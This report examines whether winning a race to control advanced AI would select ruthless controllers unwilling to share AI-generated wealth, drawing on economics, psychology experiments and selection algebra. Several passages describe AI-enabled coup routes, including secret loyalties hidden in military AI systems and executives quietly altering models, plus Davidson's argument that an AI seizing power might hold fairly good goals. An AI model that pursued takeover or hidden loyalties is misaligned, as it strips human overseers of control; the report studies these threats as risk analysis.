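# Whether winning a race for control of advanced AI selects for controllers unlikely to share

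## The cheap-sharing argument and the question of who would be sharing

Artificial intelligence that could do nearly all paid work would change who depends on whom. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give something in return. Someone who owned machines that could design, build, trade and fight would need much less from other people. Several companies are trying to build such machines, and some of their chief executives expect to succeed within a few years. In this report, "the controller" means the person or group able to decide how the machines work and who gets the wealth they produce.

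Many people who take this future seriously don't expect to be poor in it, even if they have no say in it. Their reasoning is the cheap-sharing argument, and it runs roughly like this:

1. AI makes total output vastly larger than it is today.
2. One person or a few people control the AI, and so control the output.
3. A tiny fraction of that output would make everyone on Earth well off.
4. Nearly everyone has at least some goodwill toward other people.
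5. So the controller hands over the tiny fraction, and everyone ends up well off.

### Scott Alexander's moons

The best-known version comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published at the turn of 2026, argues against a fear then circulating in Silicon Valley that once AI replaces human labour, nobody will be able to work their way up, so anyone who isn't rich by then will belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander allows that oligarchs end up in charge in a few possible futures, "a tiny shoreline" between extinction and plenty for all. Even then, he tells the worried reader, "you'll be fine". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to people worse off than himself, so "your worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

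The joke contains an argument that relies on one man's promise. Even if he keeps that promise exactly, it covers only the futures in which he is the oligarch.

After readers objected, Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that he had probably got the tone wrong, and he restated the case with figures. If the economy grows a hundredfold, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, one percent of it will be as large as today's entire economy, so sharing that one percent would keep people as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, as he imagines it might once people colonise the solar system, the necessary share drops to 0.0001 percent. He notes that Americans today redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Many of the people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in giving, and he concludes, "I expect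 the 0.0001% - 1% target to be reached."

Alexander qualifies his argument in several ways. The percentages he gives would buy today's standard of living, and a moon would presumably cost more. Workers in the industries that AI reaches first may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives, and he grants that there could be many of them. He calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny technological elite "serious concerns", but thinks they threaten democracy and freedom more than people's finances. He also admits that some people would mind a neighbour having a moon 20 percent bigger than theirs. This is a positional preference, a wish to rank above others, which other people's gains frustrate. Alexander treats it as a matter of pride among the comfortable, but it would give a controller a reason not to share at all, however little sharing cost.

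The comparison with present-day America also needs care, because government there transfers more than ten times as much money as charity does, and it raises that money through compulsory taxes. If no government can tax the controller, any sharing will depend on charity.

Alexander's other writing on the subject relies more on government than on generosity. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (January 2025), he wrote only that "maybe" a little redistribution would let the poor "live like kings", and he pointed readers to what he called a strong objection. He thought it "pretty likely" that governments would intervene and eventually level the great fortunes through taxes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly and American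 voters get a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The scenario assumes the same abundance as the moons argument ("a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone"), but people receive their share as citizens. He fears that without such a plan, and if AI advances as fast as in the group's earlier scenario, the likely result is "oligarchy or extinction".

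Rudolf Laine does a similar calculation in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at more or less any task). He imagines that rich Americans spend 1 percent of US billionaire wealth on foreigners. Billionaire wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before that 1 percent could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take eight years at two doublings a year. Laine's essay is mostly a warning about a frozen social order, and he grants the point about material comfort in passing. Seth Herd, debating a writer who goes by cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, adds the psychological part of the argument. He thinks most people have more goodwill than ill will, and that even 1 percent of so much wealth "would provide more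 material well-being than we've ever had".

### From people in general to whoever wins

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also accepts that people without any political power might live in great comfort, but only "if the powerful chose to allow it". The premise about goodwill is supposed to meet that condition but doesn't quite, because it describes people in general. The conclusion is about one person, or a handful, who won a contest that nearly everyone else lost or never entered. We can't infer the winners' goodwill from that of people in general, just as we can't infer a professional basketball player's height from the height of most adults.

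A race that favors malevolent people could make one of them a fairly likely winner, even if they are rare. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, Herd guesses that people who are plainly sadistic toward most others make up less than 1 percent of humanity. He adds that malevolent people turn up in positions of power more often than their numbers would suggest. If exactly 1 percent of adults were sadistic in this way, a lottery among all adults would pick one of them one time in a hundred. If each of them were twenty times as likely to win as an ordinary person, the winner would be one of them about one time in six. The factor of twenty is invented, and the true figure could be close to one, or below it. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility, without finding it very convincing, that supreme power would go to someone unusually competent, or to someone who took it reluctantly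 because rivals were racing to build unsafe AI.

Even a controller with ordinary goodwill might not feel it for everyone. One commenter on Laine's essay objects that Alexander's argument requires the wealthy to be altruistic toward distant strangers. The commenter thinks this kind of altruism depends on culture, which AI will probably upend, and calls its survival a "crap-shoot".

The controller may also not see sharing as a small sacrifice. The cheap-sharing argument usually assumes that additional wealth matters less the more one has, so that a second planet adds little to the first. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* accepts this for mansions but not for years of life. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the usable energy of one, and so could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. A controller who valued extra years this way would see every galaxy given up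 as a loss.

### How a few people could come to control advanced AI

Large undertakings have always needed large numbers of people, and people can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Citing these figures, 80,000 Hours argues that if AI can replace the workforce, whoever is in charge will no longer need workers' cooperation. The same could happen inside the AI companies, until very few people direct everything. The first company to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals, because better AI would speed up the development of still better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion.

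There are several ways to turn such a lead into political power. The most direct is a military coup with AI in place of soldiers. This could happen if someone had built the army's systems to obey one office-holder rather than the law, or if the plotters had hidden a loyalty to themselves in the systems before the army bought them, or if they hacked in. A slower way is to get rich. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could in principle outgrow the rest of the world economy, and a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose its financial reason to look after its voters. Those voters might not foresee this if their news and advice came from AI that favoured its makers.

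In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) focus on seizures of power. They worry about AI systems with open or secret loyalties, and about a few people having exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup would need. In *AI-enabled coups*, a newsletter version from the research group Forethought, the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are not safe from them.

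All of this is speculative. The intelligence explosion may stall, competitors may catch up, and existing institutions may hold. In the discussion under *On owning galaxies*, a commenter who is apparently Alexander argues that a chief executive could hardly manage a coup alone. The executive would have to replace the staff who train the models with loyalists competent enough not to destroy the world by accident. They would then have to alter every important model, probably over months, without anyone tipping off the government. The commenter thinks only someone at the 99.99999th percentile of megalomania would risk prison for that with a trillion dollars already on the way. If the commenter is right, lone coups are unlikely, but the rare person who carries one out is also more extreme than the ordinary ambitious executive. Another commenter replies that a whole company might turn its AI to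 its own ends much more easily.

### Which race

People use "the AI race" to mean contests at several levels. Companies compete to build the most capable systems. States also compete, above all the United States and China, which each fear what the other would do with a lead. Inside a company or a government, people compete over who gives the orders.

An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours includes all of these. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates AI research, with rivals in China and elsewhere only months behind. Fearing China, the US government brings all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2035 the AI systems that draft the council's proposals and weigh its options all serve the interests of a few executives, who could take over the council outright but don't need to.

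Winning at one level doesn't determine who wins at the next. Apex beats other companies because it has better AI, while its executives beat the council by controlling what council members see. These wins take different skills, and the people who have those skills may perhaps differ in character too. Davidson and colleagues likewise treat the concentration of capabilities between AI projects separately from concentration within the leading ones.

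### Who wins, what power does, and whether it is a person at all

80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect tyranny. The first is that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. This is a selection effect, a difference between winners and other people that arises because the contest favours certain traits. The second is that power corrupts even those who start out well. This is a power effect, a change in a person's feelings or conduct that comes from holding power.

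Selection of harsh people and the corrupting effect of power would both produce a historical record of rulers harsher than their subjects. Choosing a ruler by lottery would fix the problem if selection were the only cause, but if power were the only cause, the lottery winner would become harsh as surely as any warlord. Either effect could exist without the other, and power might even make a ruler better, as Herd argues for a ruler whom no rival can threaten.

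The controller might be a group, such as a board, a ruling party or a committee of officials, rather than one person. Its members might restrain the worst among them. They might just as easily, out of loyalty to one another, treat outsiders worse than any of them would alone. A finding about the character of individuals is therefore not enough to establish how a group of them would share.

### Some terms from psychology

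Much of the evidence on these questions comes from psychologists, who use the term "prosocial behaviour" for conduct that benefits other people, such as giving blood. One common way to measure it is the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Someone who receives $10 and passes $3 to a stranger has given up $3 with nothing to gain. The game is a small-scale version of the cheap-sharing question, except that sharing isn't cheap in the laboratory, because the giver loses every dollar they share.

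The dark triad consists of three personality traits: narcissism, a grand sense of one's own importance; Machiavellianism, cold and calculating manipulation; and psychopathy, a combination of callousness and impulsiveness. The dark tetrad adds sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, and a high score is not a diagnosis. The traits would affect sharing differently. A narcissist might give generously to win admiration. A sadist may want other people to be worse off, and would still want that if sharing required less sacrifice.

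An effect size measures how strong a relation is. Psychologists use the correlation r to measure how closely two things vary together, such as a trait and a person's rank at work. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. At r = 0.3, about 60 percent of the people in the upper half on the trait are also in the upper half on rank, compared with 50 percent by chance. Psychologists measure differences between groups with d, or the closely related g, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If leaders scored half a standard deviation above other people on callousness (d = 0.5), the average leader would be more callous than about 69 percent of other people.

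This modest shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. If callousness follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 6.7 percent of the leaders are at least two standard deviations above the general average, compared with 2.3 percent of ordinary people. That is nearly three times the share.

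## How much goodwill cheap sharing requires

The cheap-sharing argument can hold even if the controller is mostly selfish. Simple algebra shows how much goodwill the controller would need, and which kinds of controller would keep everything no matter how rich they became.

Suppose the controller has wealth W to use each year. They keep an amount c for themselves and give the rest, g, to everyone else. Let their satisfaction with the split be

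ln(c) + w·ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises ever more slowly, so that going from one mansion to two adds as much satisfaction as going from a thousand to two thousand. The number w is the weight on others, meaning how much the controller values other people's welfare relative to their own. At w = 0.01, doubling everyone else's income pleases the controller one-hundredth as much as doubling their own.

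The controller has found the best split when moving one more dollar either way no longer helps. The last dollar kept adds 1/c to their satisfaction, and the last dollar given away adds w/g. These are equal when g = wc, and since c and g add up to W,

g = W · w/(1 + w).

The controller gives away a share of W equal to w/(1 + w), which is almost the same as w when w is small. Suppose W is $10,000 trillion a year, somewhat under a hundred times what the world produces now, and 8 billion people split the gift equally. A weight w of 0.01 then gives each person about $12,400 a year, a little less than current world output per person. A weight of 0.0001 gives each person about $125 a year.

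More growth can make up for less goodwill. In an economy of $100 million trillion, close to the millionfold growth Scott Alexander imagined, the controller with a weight of 0.0001 would give each person $1.25 million. Even one with a weight of one in a million would give each person $12,500.

These weights apply to humanity as a whole. Divided among 8 billion people, a weight of 0.01 is about a trillionth per person. If the controller instead valued each stranger a millionth as much as themselves, and those small concerns added up, the total weight would be 8,000 and they would give away more than 99.9 percent of their wealth. Hardly any rich person gives away that share today, so concern for strangers doesn't seem to add up this way.

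Using a logarithm also assumes some generosity, because ln(g) falls without limit as g approaches zero. A controller with any goodwill at all will therefore never leave others with nothing. More realistically, other people already have some income of their own, b, so ln(g) becomes ln(b + g). The best gift is then (wW − b)/(1 + w), or nothing if that is negative. With W at $10,000 trillion and w at 0.01, the controller stops giving once everyone else has $100 trillion between them, or $12,500 each. Goodwill of this kind provides a floor, which is only about $125 each at w = 0.0001.

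### Controllers whom wealth doesn't make generous

Some people never feel they have enough. If a controller values each extra dollar spent on itself as much as the last, its satisfaction becomes c + w·ln(g). Keeping another dollar always adds 1, while giving another dollar adds w/g, so the controller gives until g = w. That amount stays the same however large W grows. If it is $1 trillion a year, everyone gets $125 a year.

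A controller who values galaxies for the extra years of life each one could provide would have a use for everything they might otherwise share. So might an idealist who wanted to fill the universe with temples, or with whatever kind of mind they thought best, even though such a person might not be selfish in the usual sense.

Most appetites probably lie in between. Economists often use a number, η, to describe how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. It is 0 for the insatiable controller and 1 for the logarithm. The best gift is then g = w·c^η. At η = 0.5, a controller who spends a hundred times more on themselves gives only ten times more. At η = 2, the gift grows faster than the controller's own spending, and a rich enough controller gives away nearly everything. How fast the controller's appetite flattens can therefore matter more than how selfish they are at the start.

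Indifference means a weight of exactly zero, so the gift is zero at any W. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering people who expected superintelligent machines to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he doesn't want to. Yudkowsky thinks that whether someone gives depends almost entirely on whether they want to, and very little on how much they have.

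Yudkowsky is writing about machines, and he adds that he isn't accusing Arnault of never having done any good. Few humans are indifferent to everyone, but many may be nearly indifferent to most people, which would be enough to defeat the argument. A controller with w = 0.01 who cared only about 10 million compatriots would give each of them nearly $10 million a year and the rest of the world nothing.

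A malicious controller puts negative weight on other people's welfare, so they give nothing and may spend money on doing harm. Great wealth makes this worse, because they can afford harm as easily as help.

A positional preference is different from malice, since the controller has nothing against other people except that they might come too close. Suppose the controller also cares about the ratio of their own wealth to everyone else's, with strength p. Their satisfaction is

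ln(c) + w·ln(g) + p·ln(c/g)

and the share they give works out at (w − p)/(1 + w) as long as w is larger than p. With w = 0.01 and p = 0.009, each person's $12,400 shrinks to about $1,240. Once p reaches 0.01 the gift is zero, and W has dropped out of the matter entirely. In practice such a controller might give the least they could get away with, perhaps enough to prevent a revolt.

How much goodwill sharing requires depends partly on what the controller wants to be ahead in. Someone who only wants to be the richest person alive can give everyone $12,500 a year out of the $10,000 trillion and still have about 800 billion times as much as anyone else. But sharing conflicts with what they want if they care about the size of the gap, or if they want other people to have to ask them for things.

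A controller that keeps 99 percent of everything and shares the rest still does what the cheap-sharing argument predicts. Ordinary selfishness therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but indifference, malice, insatiable aims or a strong enough desire for superiority could.

### The urge to lord it over others

Seth Herd's debating opponent, cousin_it, thinks the moons argument overlooks this last possibility. Powerful people have some charity, cousin_it grants, but they also have other small urges, including an urge to dominate others. In the cheap-sharing argument, a 1 percent urge to be kind is multiplied by an enormous fortune, but a 1 percent urge to dominate would be multiplied by the same fortune. With a large enough gap in power, cousin_it expects the bad urges to show more than the charitable ones. Some powerless people would live in pleasant zones run by charitable owners, and many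 others in zones run by someone worse.

The symmetry holds, but whether the bad urges would show more is a separate question that depends on how common and strong they are.

A controller could also want to dominate people without being stingy. One who wants courtiers or servants has to keep them alive, and may keep them in comfort. Everyone could then be materially well off, as the cheap-sharing argument predicts, and still be subject to one person's will. A controller could also be both charitable and cruel, spending 1 percent of their wealth to feed 8 billion people and a small part of the rest to torment a few thousand enemies.

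One answer to cousin_it is that people who want to stand above others often want admiration, and giving may be the easiest way to get it. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about lasting fame. Christians still honour St Veronica for lending Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. In the algebra, a love of admiration has the same effect as goodwill. A controller who cares nothing for others but puts a weight of 0.01 on the admiration that gifts bring will give exactly as much as one with w = 0.01.

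Veronica, however, is admired for giving one cloth to one man, so winning admiration may not require making everyone rich. The admirers may not have to be people who already exist, either. In one future described in Astral Codex Ten, plutocrats rule separate planets as god-kings and compete for subjects, probably by offering better living conditions. In another, they settle the galaxy with their own descendants or with people designed to their specifications. A sole controller would face no competition for subjects and could create people designed to admire them. Someone who prefers submission to gratitude can get it by refusing to share.

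### Paying to make other people poorer

Economists have looked for such tastes by letting people pay to destroy one another's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Everyone first gambled for ten rounds with money from the experimenters. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and a further gift, and everybody knew it. They entered the last stage with about £11 on average, against about £6 for the others. Each player could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", the others' money at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound, with no financial gain from doing so.

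Even so, 62.5 percent of the players burned money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. People burned less when the price reached 25 pence, but they were about as likely to burn some. Leaving out players who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions barely changed the proportion who burned money.

Most of this burning came from motives that a controller wouldn't have. Players burned the richest players' money most, and poorer players especially targeted undeserved gifts, whereas a controller has nobody richer to envy. Favoured players often seem to have burned money because they expected an attack. One wrote afterwards that he knew the others would come for him, "So I fried them first". About 15 percent of the favoured players who burned money burned the poorer players' money at least as much as their fellow favourite's. That looks more like a wish to keep others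 down, although fear could explain it too.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed any reason to strike first. After everyone had chosen, a random draw picked one player, and only that player's choices took effect. Almost half the players still chose to burn, destroying about 23 percent of the others' earnings. Three in four burned richer players' earnings at least as much as poorer players', so envy or a sense of unfairness probably still drove much of the destruction.

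*The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh 2009) introduced the joy-of-destruction game to take out inequality as well. Two players start with sums that are equal on average, and each can destroy the other's money for no gain. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago 2026) reviews the many versions since. In the original, destruction was free. Players chose it 8.5 percent of the time when the victim was sure to find out, and almost 40 percent when chance might also have destroyed the money, giving them cover. Shame apparently restrains many people who would otherwise do harm, but a controller might be able to hide a great deal.

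Games in which one player can harm the other without retaliation come closest to the controller's position. Jeon and Mago report four such experiments. Abbink and de Haan found a destruction rate of 77.8 percent when both players could strike, and no destruction when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found that the share of participants who struck fell from about half to 4 percent when the other player couldn't strike. Chowdhury and colleagues found a rate of 11 percent in the one-sided game, and Kessler and colleagues found 15.5 percent. So between none and about a sixth of ordinary people harmed a stranger who had done nothing to them and posed no threat. Real controllers would also have enemies, and when Chowdhury and colleagues told American participants which party the other person supported, destruction rose among both Republicans and Democrats.

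How often people destroy money depends heavily on the game. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants, who destroyed money on about 30 percent of their opportunities. The rate ranged from 14 percent in games built around cooperation to 60 percent in games built around feuds. People destroyed money less often when luck had put them ahead of the other player. This is mildly reassuring about a controller, who would be further ahead than anyone has ever been.

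Some people seem to enjoy harm for its own sake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain* describes an experiment in which 71 people chose among unpleasant jobs such as cleaning toilets, enduring pain and grinding up live bugs, which were protected by a hidden barrier. The 26.8 percent who chose to kill bugs scored highest on a scale of sadistic impulses, and the most sadistic of them reported more pleasure in the task. Killing insects is very different from hurting people, so the 26.8 percent figure is not an estimate of how many people are sadists.

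All these experiments used small sums, so they can't show whether p would exceed w in someone with a planet to give away. But they support cousin_it's view that kind and unkind urges can live in the same person. Jeon and Mago describe a field experiment with Namibian herders in which 16 percent of those who destroyed another player's money had also contributed more than the median to a common fund. Jeon and Mago suggest that some people simply enjoy affecting what happens to others, for better or worse.

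## How a contest for power selects for character

The case for expecting a ruthless controller rests on four premises:

1. Ruthless people seek power more than other people do.
2. They accept means that others refuse, such as lying, betraying allies and breaking the law.
3. Those means raise the chance of winning.
4. The traits that help people win also make them less willing to share.

If ruthless people try harder to gain power, use more unfair tactics, and are more likely to win as a result, winners will be more ruthless than people in general. That wouldn't make winners less likely to share what they could easily spare, though, unless ruthless people are also less likely to share.

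The differences don't have to be large to have a large combined effect, because they multiply. Suppose 1 percent of adults are ruthless. If ruthless people are three times as likely as others to enter a contest for power, and three times as likely to win once they enter, the winner will be ruthless about 8 percent of the time. But if other people's distrust makes ruthless entrants only a third as likely to win, that cancels their greater likelihood of entering, and the winner will be ruthless 1 percent of the time, the same as in a lottery among all adults.

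### Hayek's whipping-master

The best-known version of the argument is "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). Hayek argues that decent people couldn't run a totalitarian system for everyone's good, because the system would keep putting bad people in charge. Many people at the time believed instead that totalitarian regimes were cruel because thugs happened to have founded them. Caldwell, in *The Publication History of The Road to Serfdom*, traces the book to a memo from the early 1930s, in which Hayek disputed the popular idea that fascism was the last gasp of a failed capitalism.

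A would-be dictator needs a large and united following, and Hayek gives three reasons why that following won't consist of the best people. Educated people disagree about values, so the largest group who think alike will tend to have lower standards. The dictator can enlarge this group with gullible people who accept the opinions they are given. And he can hold them all together most easily with a common enemy, since people agree more readily on hating someone than on a positive goal.

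Once in power, a dictator needs people to spy, intimidate and run the camps. People with ordinary morals don't want these jobs, so, as Hayek writes, "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". He cites his fellow economist Frank Knight, who thought people who dislike wielding power were about as likely to end up running such a state as a very tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

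Hayek also describes people who lost because they had scruples. The socialist parties of Germany and Italy wanted a planned society but wouldn't use the methods it required, and they declined to take over the government. The fascists were more willing to use those methods.

Hayek reasoned from how totalitarian regimes work and didn't systematically compare their leaders with other leaders. Much of his mechanism also depends on the dictator needing people. A controller whose machines do the policing needs neither a mass party nor a whipping-master, which removes much of the selection Hayek describes but also the possibility that the whipping-master will refuse. Hayek also thought every totalitarian dictator would soon have to choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing, and machine policing doesn't remove that choice. A company that wins by building better AI may never face it, but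 an executive who has to deceive a board or overthrow a government will.

### Malevolent people in high places

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus more on a leader's personality than on the type of regime. They call people malevolent if they show clear signs of very high levels of at least some dark tetrad traits. They write that such people "often" rise to power, and list Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and several others. They suggest that narcissism and Machiavellianism often come with an obsession with power or fame, and may also help people get it. Where the rule of law has collapsed, people reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage, so they expect revolutions to favour malevolent people and democracies to favour more trustworthy ones.

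A list of terrible dictators proves that malevolent people can win, but to estimate how often they do, we would also have to count the rulers who weren't malevolent and the contenders who lost, some of whom may have been as bad as the people who beat them. Althaus and Baumann name several autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent, including Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. They admit that historians may notice dark traits more readily in rulers who did great harm. They claim only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among leaders in general.

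A footnote in their article also compares contests with a lottery. Fierce competition might put malevolent people in charge more often than a lottery would, and a good selection procedure might do so less often. So we need to find out which of these an AI race resembles.

### Who would be willing to take over

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, applies the argument to someone who uses AI to seize control of the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), he asks whether this would be worse than AI seizing control for itself. He leans towards thinking it would, though he calls the piece a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. His reasons are partly that today's AI systems seem to him kinder and more honest than people, and partly to do with the kind of people who would attempt a takeover.

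If only people whose values fall below some threshold would be willing to take over, their values are worse on average than those of the whole population, and much worse if the distribution has a long tail of bad values. Davidson thinks it may well have one, since people vary massively in how moral they are. He expects those willing to take over to be more likely than others to have dark-triad traits, and he thinks the selection could be very strong. He also considers humans more likely than AI to do evil things out of sadism or revenge.

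Davidson then says that the line isn't quite the right picture, because whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more power, so people who hold back mostly do so because they are unwilling to take it by force or fraud. Davidson uses this to argue that an AI that seized power might still have fairly good goals. The same reasoning applies to people. An idealist who would break any law to end poverty might seize power as readily as a narcissist would, while a miser who respects the law would not. A coup is therefore strong evidence that its leader has few scruples, and weaker evidence that they are stingy.

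Another of Davidson's reasons for hope is that a world leader with dark traits might act more morally once their power was secure. People with these traits often behave badly because it gets them something, and a leader surrounded by abundance has less to gain by mistreating others. This change is more plausible for a manipulator, who lies to get ahead, than for a sadist, who would still enjoy hurting people after every rival had gone.

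### How far the winners differ from everyone else

To estimate how much difference selection could make, suppose callousness and success in the contest both follow bell curves across the population, with a correlation of r, and only the top 1 in 1,000 win. Winners must then score at least 3.09 standard deviations above average on success, and their mean score is 3.37. (The 3.37 is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, about 0.00337, divided by 0.001, the fraction of people beyond it.) Because the correlation is r, winners are on average 3.37r standard deviations more callous than the average person.

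With a weak correlation of r = 0.07, the average winner is 0.24 standard deviations more callous than the average person. With r = 0.3, which is strong for a personality trait, the difference is 1.0 standard deviation, so the average winner is more callous than about 84 percent of people.

Selection has a larger effect at the extreme. The most callous 1 percent of the population score at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. At r = 0.3, winners score 1.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.96, so the 2.33 threshold is only 1.37 of their own standard deviations above their average. About 8.5 percent of winners reach it.

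| How many people win | Average shift at r = 0.07 | Winners from the most callous 1% | Average shift at r = 0.3 | Winners from the most callous 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12 | 1.4% | 0.53 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.8% | 1.0 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 2.4% | 1.5 | 19% |

Sharing that costs the controller little could survive the shift in the average. Suppose a person of average callousness puts a weight of 0.01 on others, and each additional standard deviation of callousness divides this weight by ten. This rate is invented for illustration and is rather steep. In the $10,000 trillion economy, the average person would then give everyone $12,400 a year, and the typical winner at r = 0.3 would give about $1,200. An economy ten times larger would make up the difference. But a controller who is indifferent to other people, or wants them to suffer, would not share however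 large the economy was. Such people are presumably concentrated among the most callous, so the rise from 1 percent to 8.5 percent is more worrying than the shift in the average.

One objection is that none of this matters if winners succeed mostly through ability. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that running an autocracy correlates somewhat with being evil, but argues that most of the selection must be for competence. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want after learning and reflecting as much as they liked.) In the comments, the post's author guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil.

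These claims are compatible with a serious selection effect. If the correlation r between evil and success were 0.26, the average winner of a one-in-a-million contest would be 1.28 standard deviations above average in evil, which is the 90th percentile. Differences in evil would then account for less than 7 percent of the variation in success. Even if the rest came from ability and luck, the contest would promote terrible people far more often than a lottery would.

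### Several rounds and a short list

These figures assume bell curves, a single round and a contest open to everyone. Real contests for power are different in all three respects.

Nobody knows whether the same correlation holds at the extremes. Very callous people may do worse than moderately callous ones, because callousness often comes with recklessness. *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to Althaus and Baumann's article, notes that psychopathy, especially its impulsive and antisocial side, is associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness. If the most callous people mostly ruin their own lives, the table overstates how many of them win. But people who are both callous and self-controlled may do very well. Psychologists know least about them because they seldom end up in the prisons or clinics where researchers could study them.

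People usually reach the top in stages, which can make selection stronger. Suppose there are three rounds, each letting through one person in ten, with r = 0.3 and independent luck in each. One person in 1,000 still wins, but the winners are now about 1.5 standard deviations more callous than average, and about 17 percent of them come from the most callous 1 percent. This is because a gentle person has to be lucky three times instead of once, while a callous person has the same advantage in every round.

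The effect is smaller if luck also carries over, as it does for someone whose rich family or powerful patron helps at every stage. It can reverse if different stages reward different things. The founder of an AI company has to attract researchers, raise money, keep the board's support and deal with governments, and a trait that helps with investors may drive away researchers.

By the time anyone is close to controlling advanced AI, the field may have narrowed to a few executives and officials. The most successful of five people is on average only 1.16 standard deviations above the group's mean success. Even if callousness correlated with success at r = 0.3, the winner would on average be only about a third of a within-group standard deviation more callous than the group's mean. Most of the selection would already have happened in hiring, fundraising, office politics and elections, much of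 it in contests that nobody thought of as a race to control the world.

The outcome then depends on who is on the short list. Five people chosen at random would include at least one of the most callous 1 percent about one time in twenty. If each had the 8.5 percent chance from the table, the probability would be more than a third. A vicious final round may pick the harshest of the five, but it can't pick someone that callous if nobody on the list is. Once we know who the five are, we should also learn more from their records than from any average, unless the worst of them are good at hiding their character.

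Some contests may select much more strongly than any of this. *What is malevolence?* suggests that in groups like North Korea's leadership, it may barely matter how rare malevolent people are in the population. If r were 0.6, about 35 percent of the top 1 in 1,000 would come from the most callous 1 percent.

### What else a contest rewards

Some direct evidence supports the premise that ruthless people seek power more than others do. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four dark tetrad traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger motivation to gain power. But other people seek power too. Someone might join an AI race because they love the science or fear what a rival would build.

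Ruthless people, almost by definition, accept means that others refuse, but conviction can lead people who aren't ruthless to accept them too. Hayek thought that most supporters of totalitarian regimes approved of terrible acts, and even took part in them, out of unselfish devotion to an ideal. Similarly, an AI executive who sincerely believes that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe may lie to regulators with a clear conscience.

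The weakest of the premises is that ruthless means help people win. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps et al., 2020) reports two studies that measured the personalities of American students and asked them roughly 14 years later how much power they had in their jobs. Disagreeable people, who tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, had risen no higher than agreeable ones. They intimidated people more, which helped them, but they were less generous to colleagues, which hurt them about as much. Anderson said that alliances are "generally important to power in all areas of life", although he noted that the studies don't directly address electoral politics (Medical Xpress, 2020). The studies also followed ordinary careers, and few participants can have come near the power at stake in an AI race.

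Allies are an obstacle to ruthless people only if they notice the ruthlessness. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and that Churchill acknowledged this but was confident he wasn't making the same mistake about Stalin. Harry Truman also believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomacy. Narcissists in particular often charm people at first and fall out of favour later, and by then it may be impossible to remove one who has won the contest.

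AI might also make allies less necessary. Reynolds, writing about Anderson's research for the British Psychological Society, notes that disagreeable people may rise more easily in work where helping others is neither valued nor useful. Work in an organisation staffed by machines might be like that. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Qureshi that even the largest projects could stop needing people. If they did, someone no human would willingly work for could still run a huge one.

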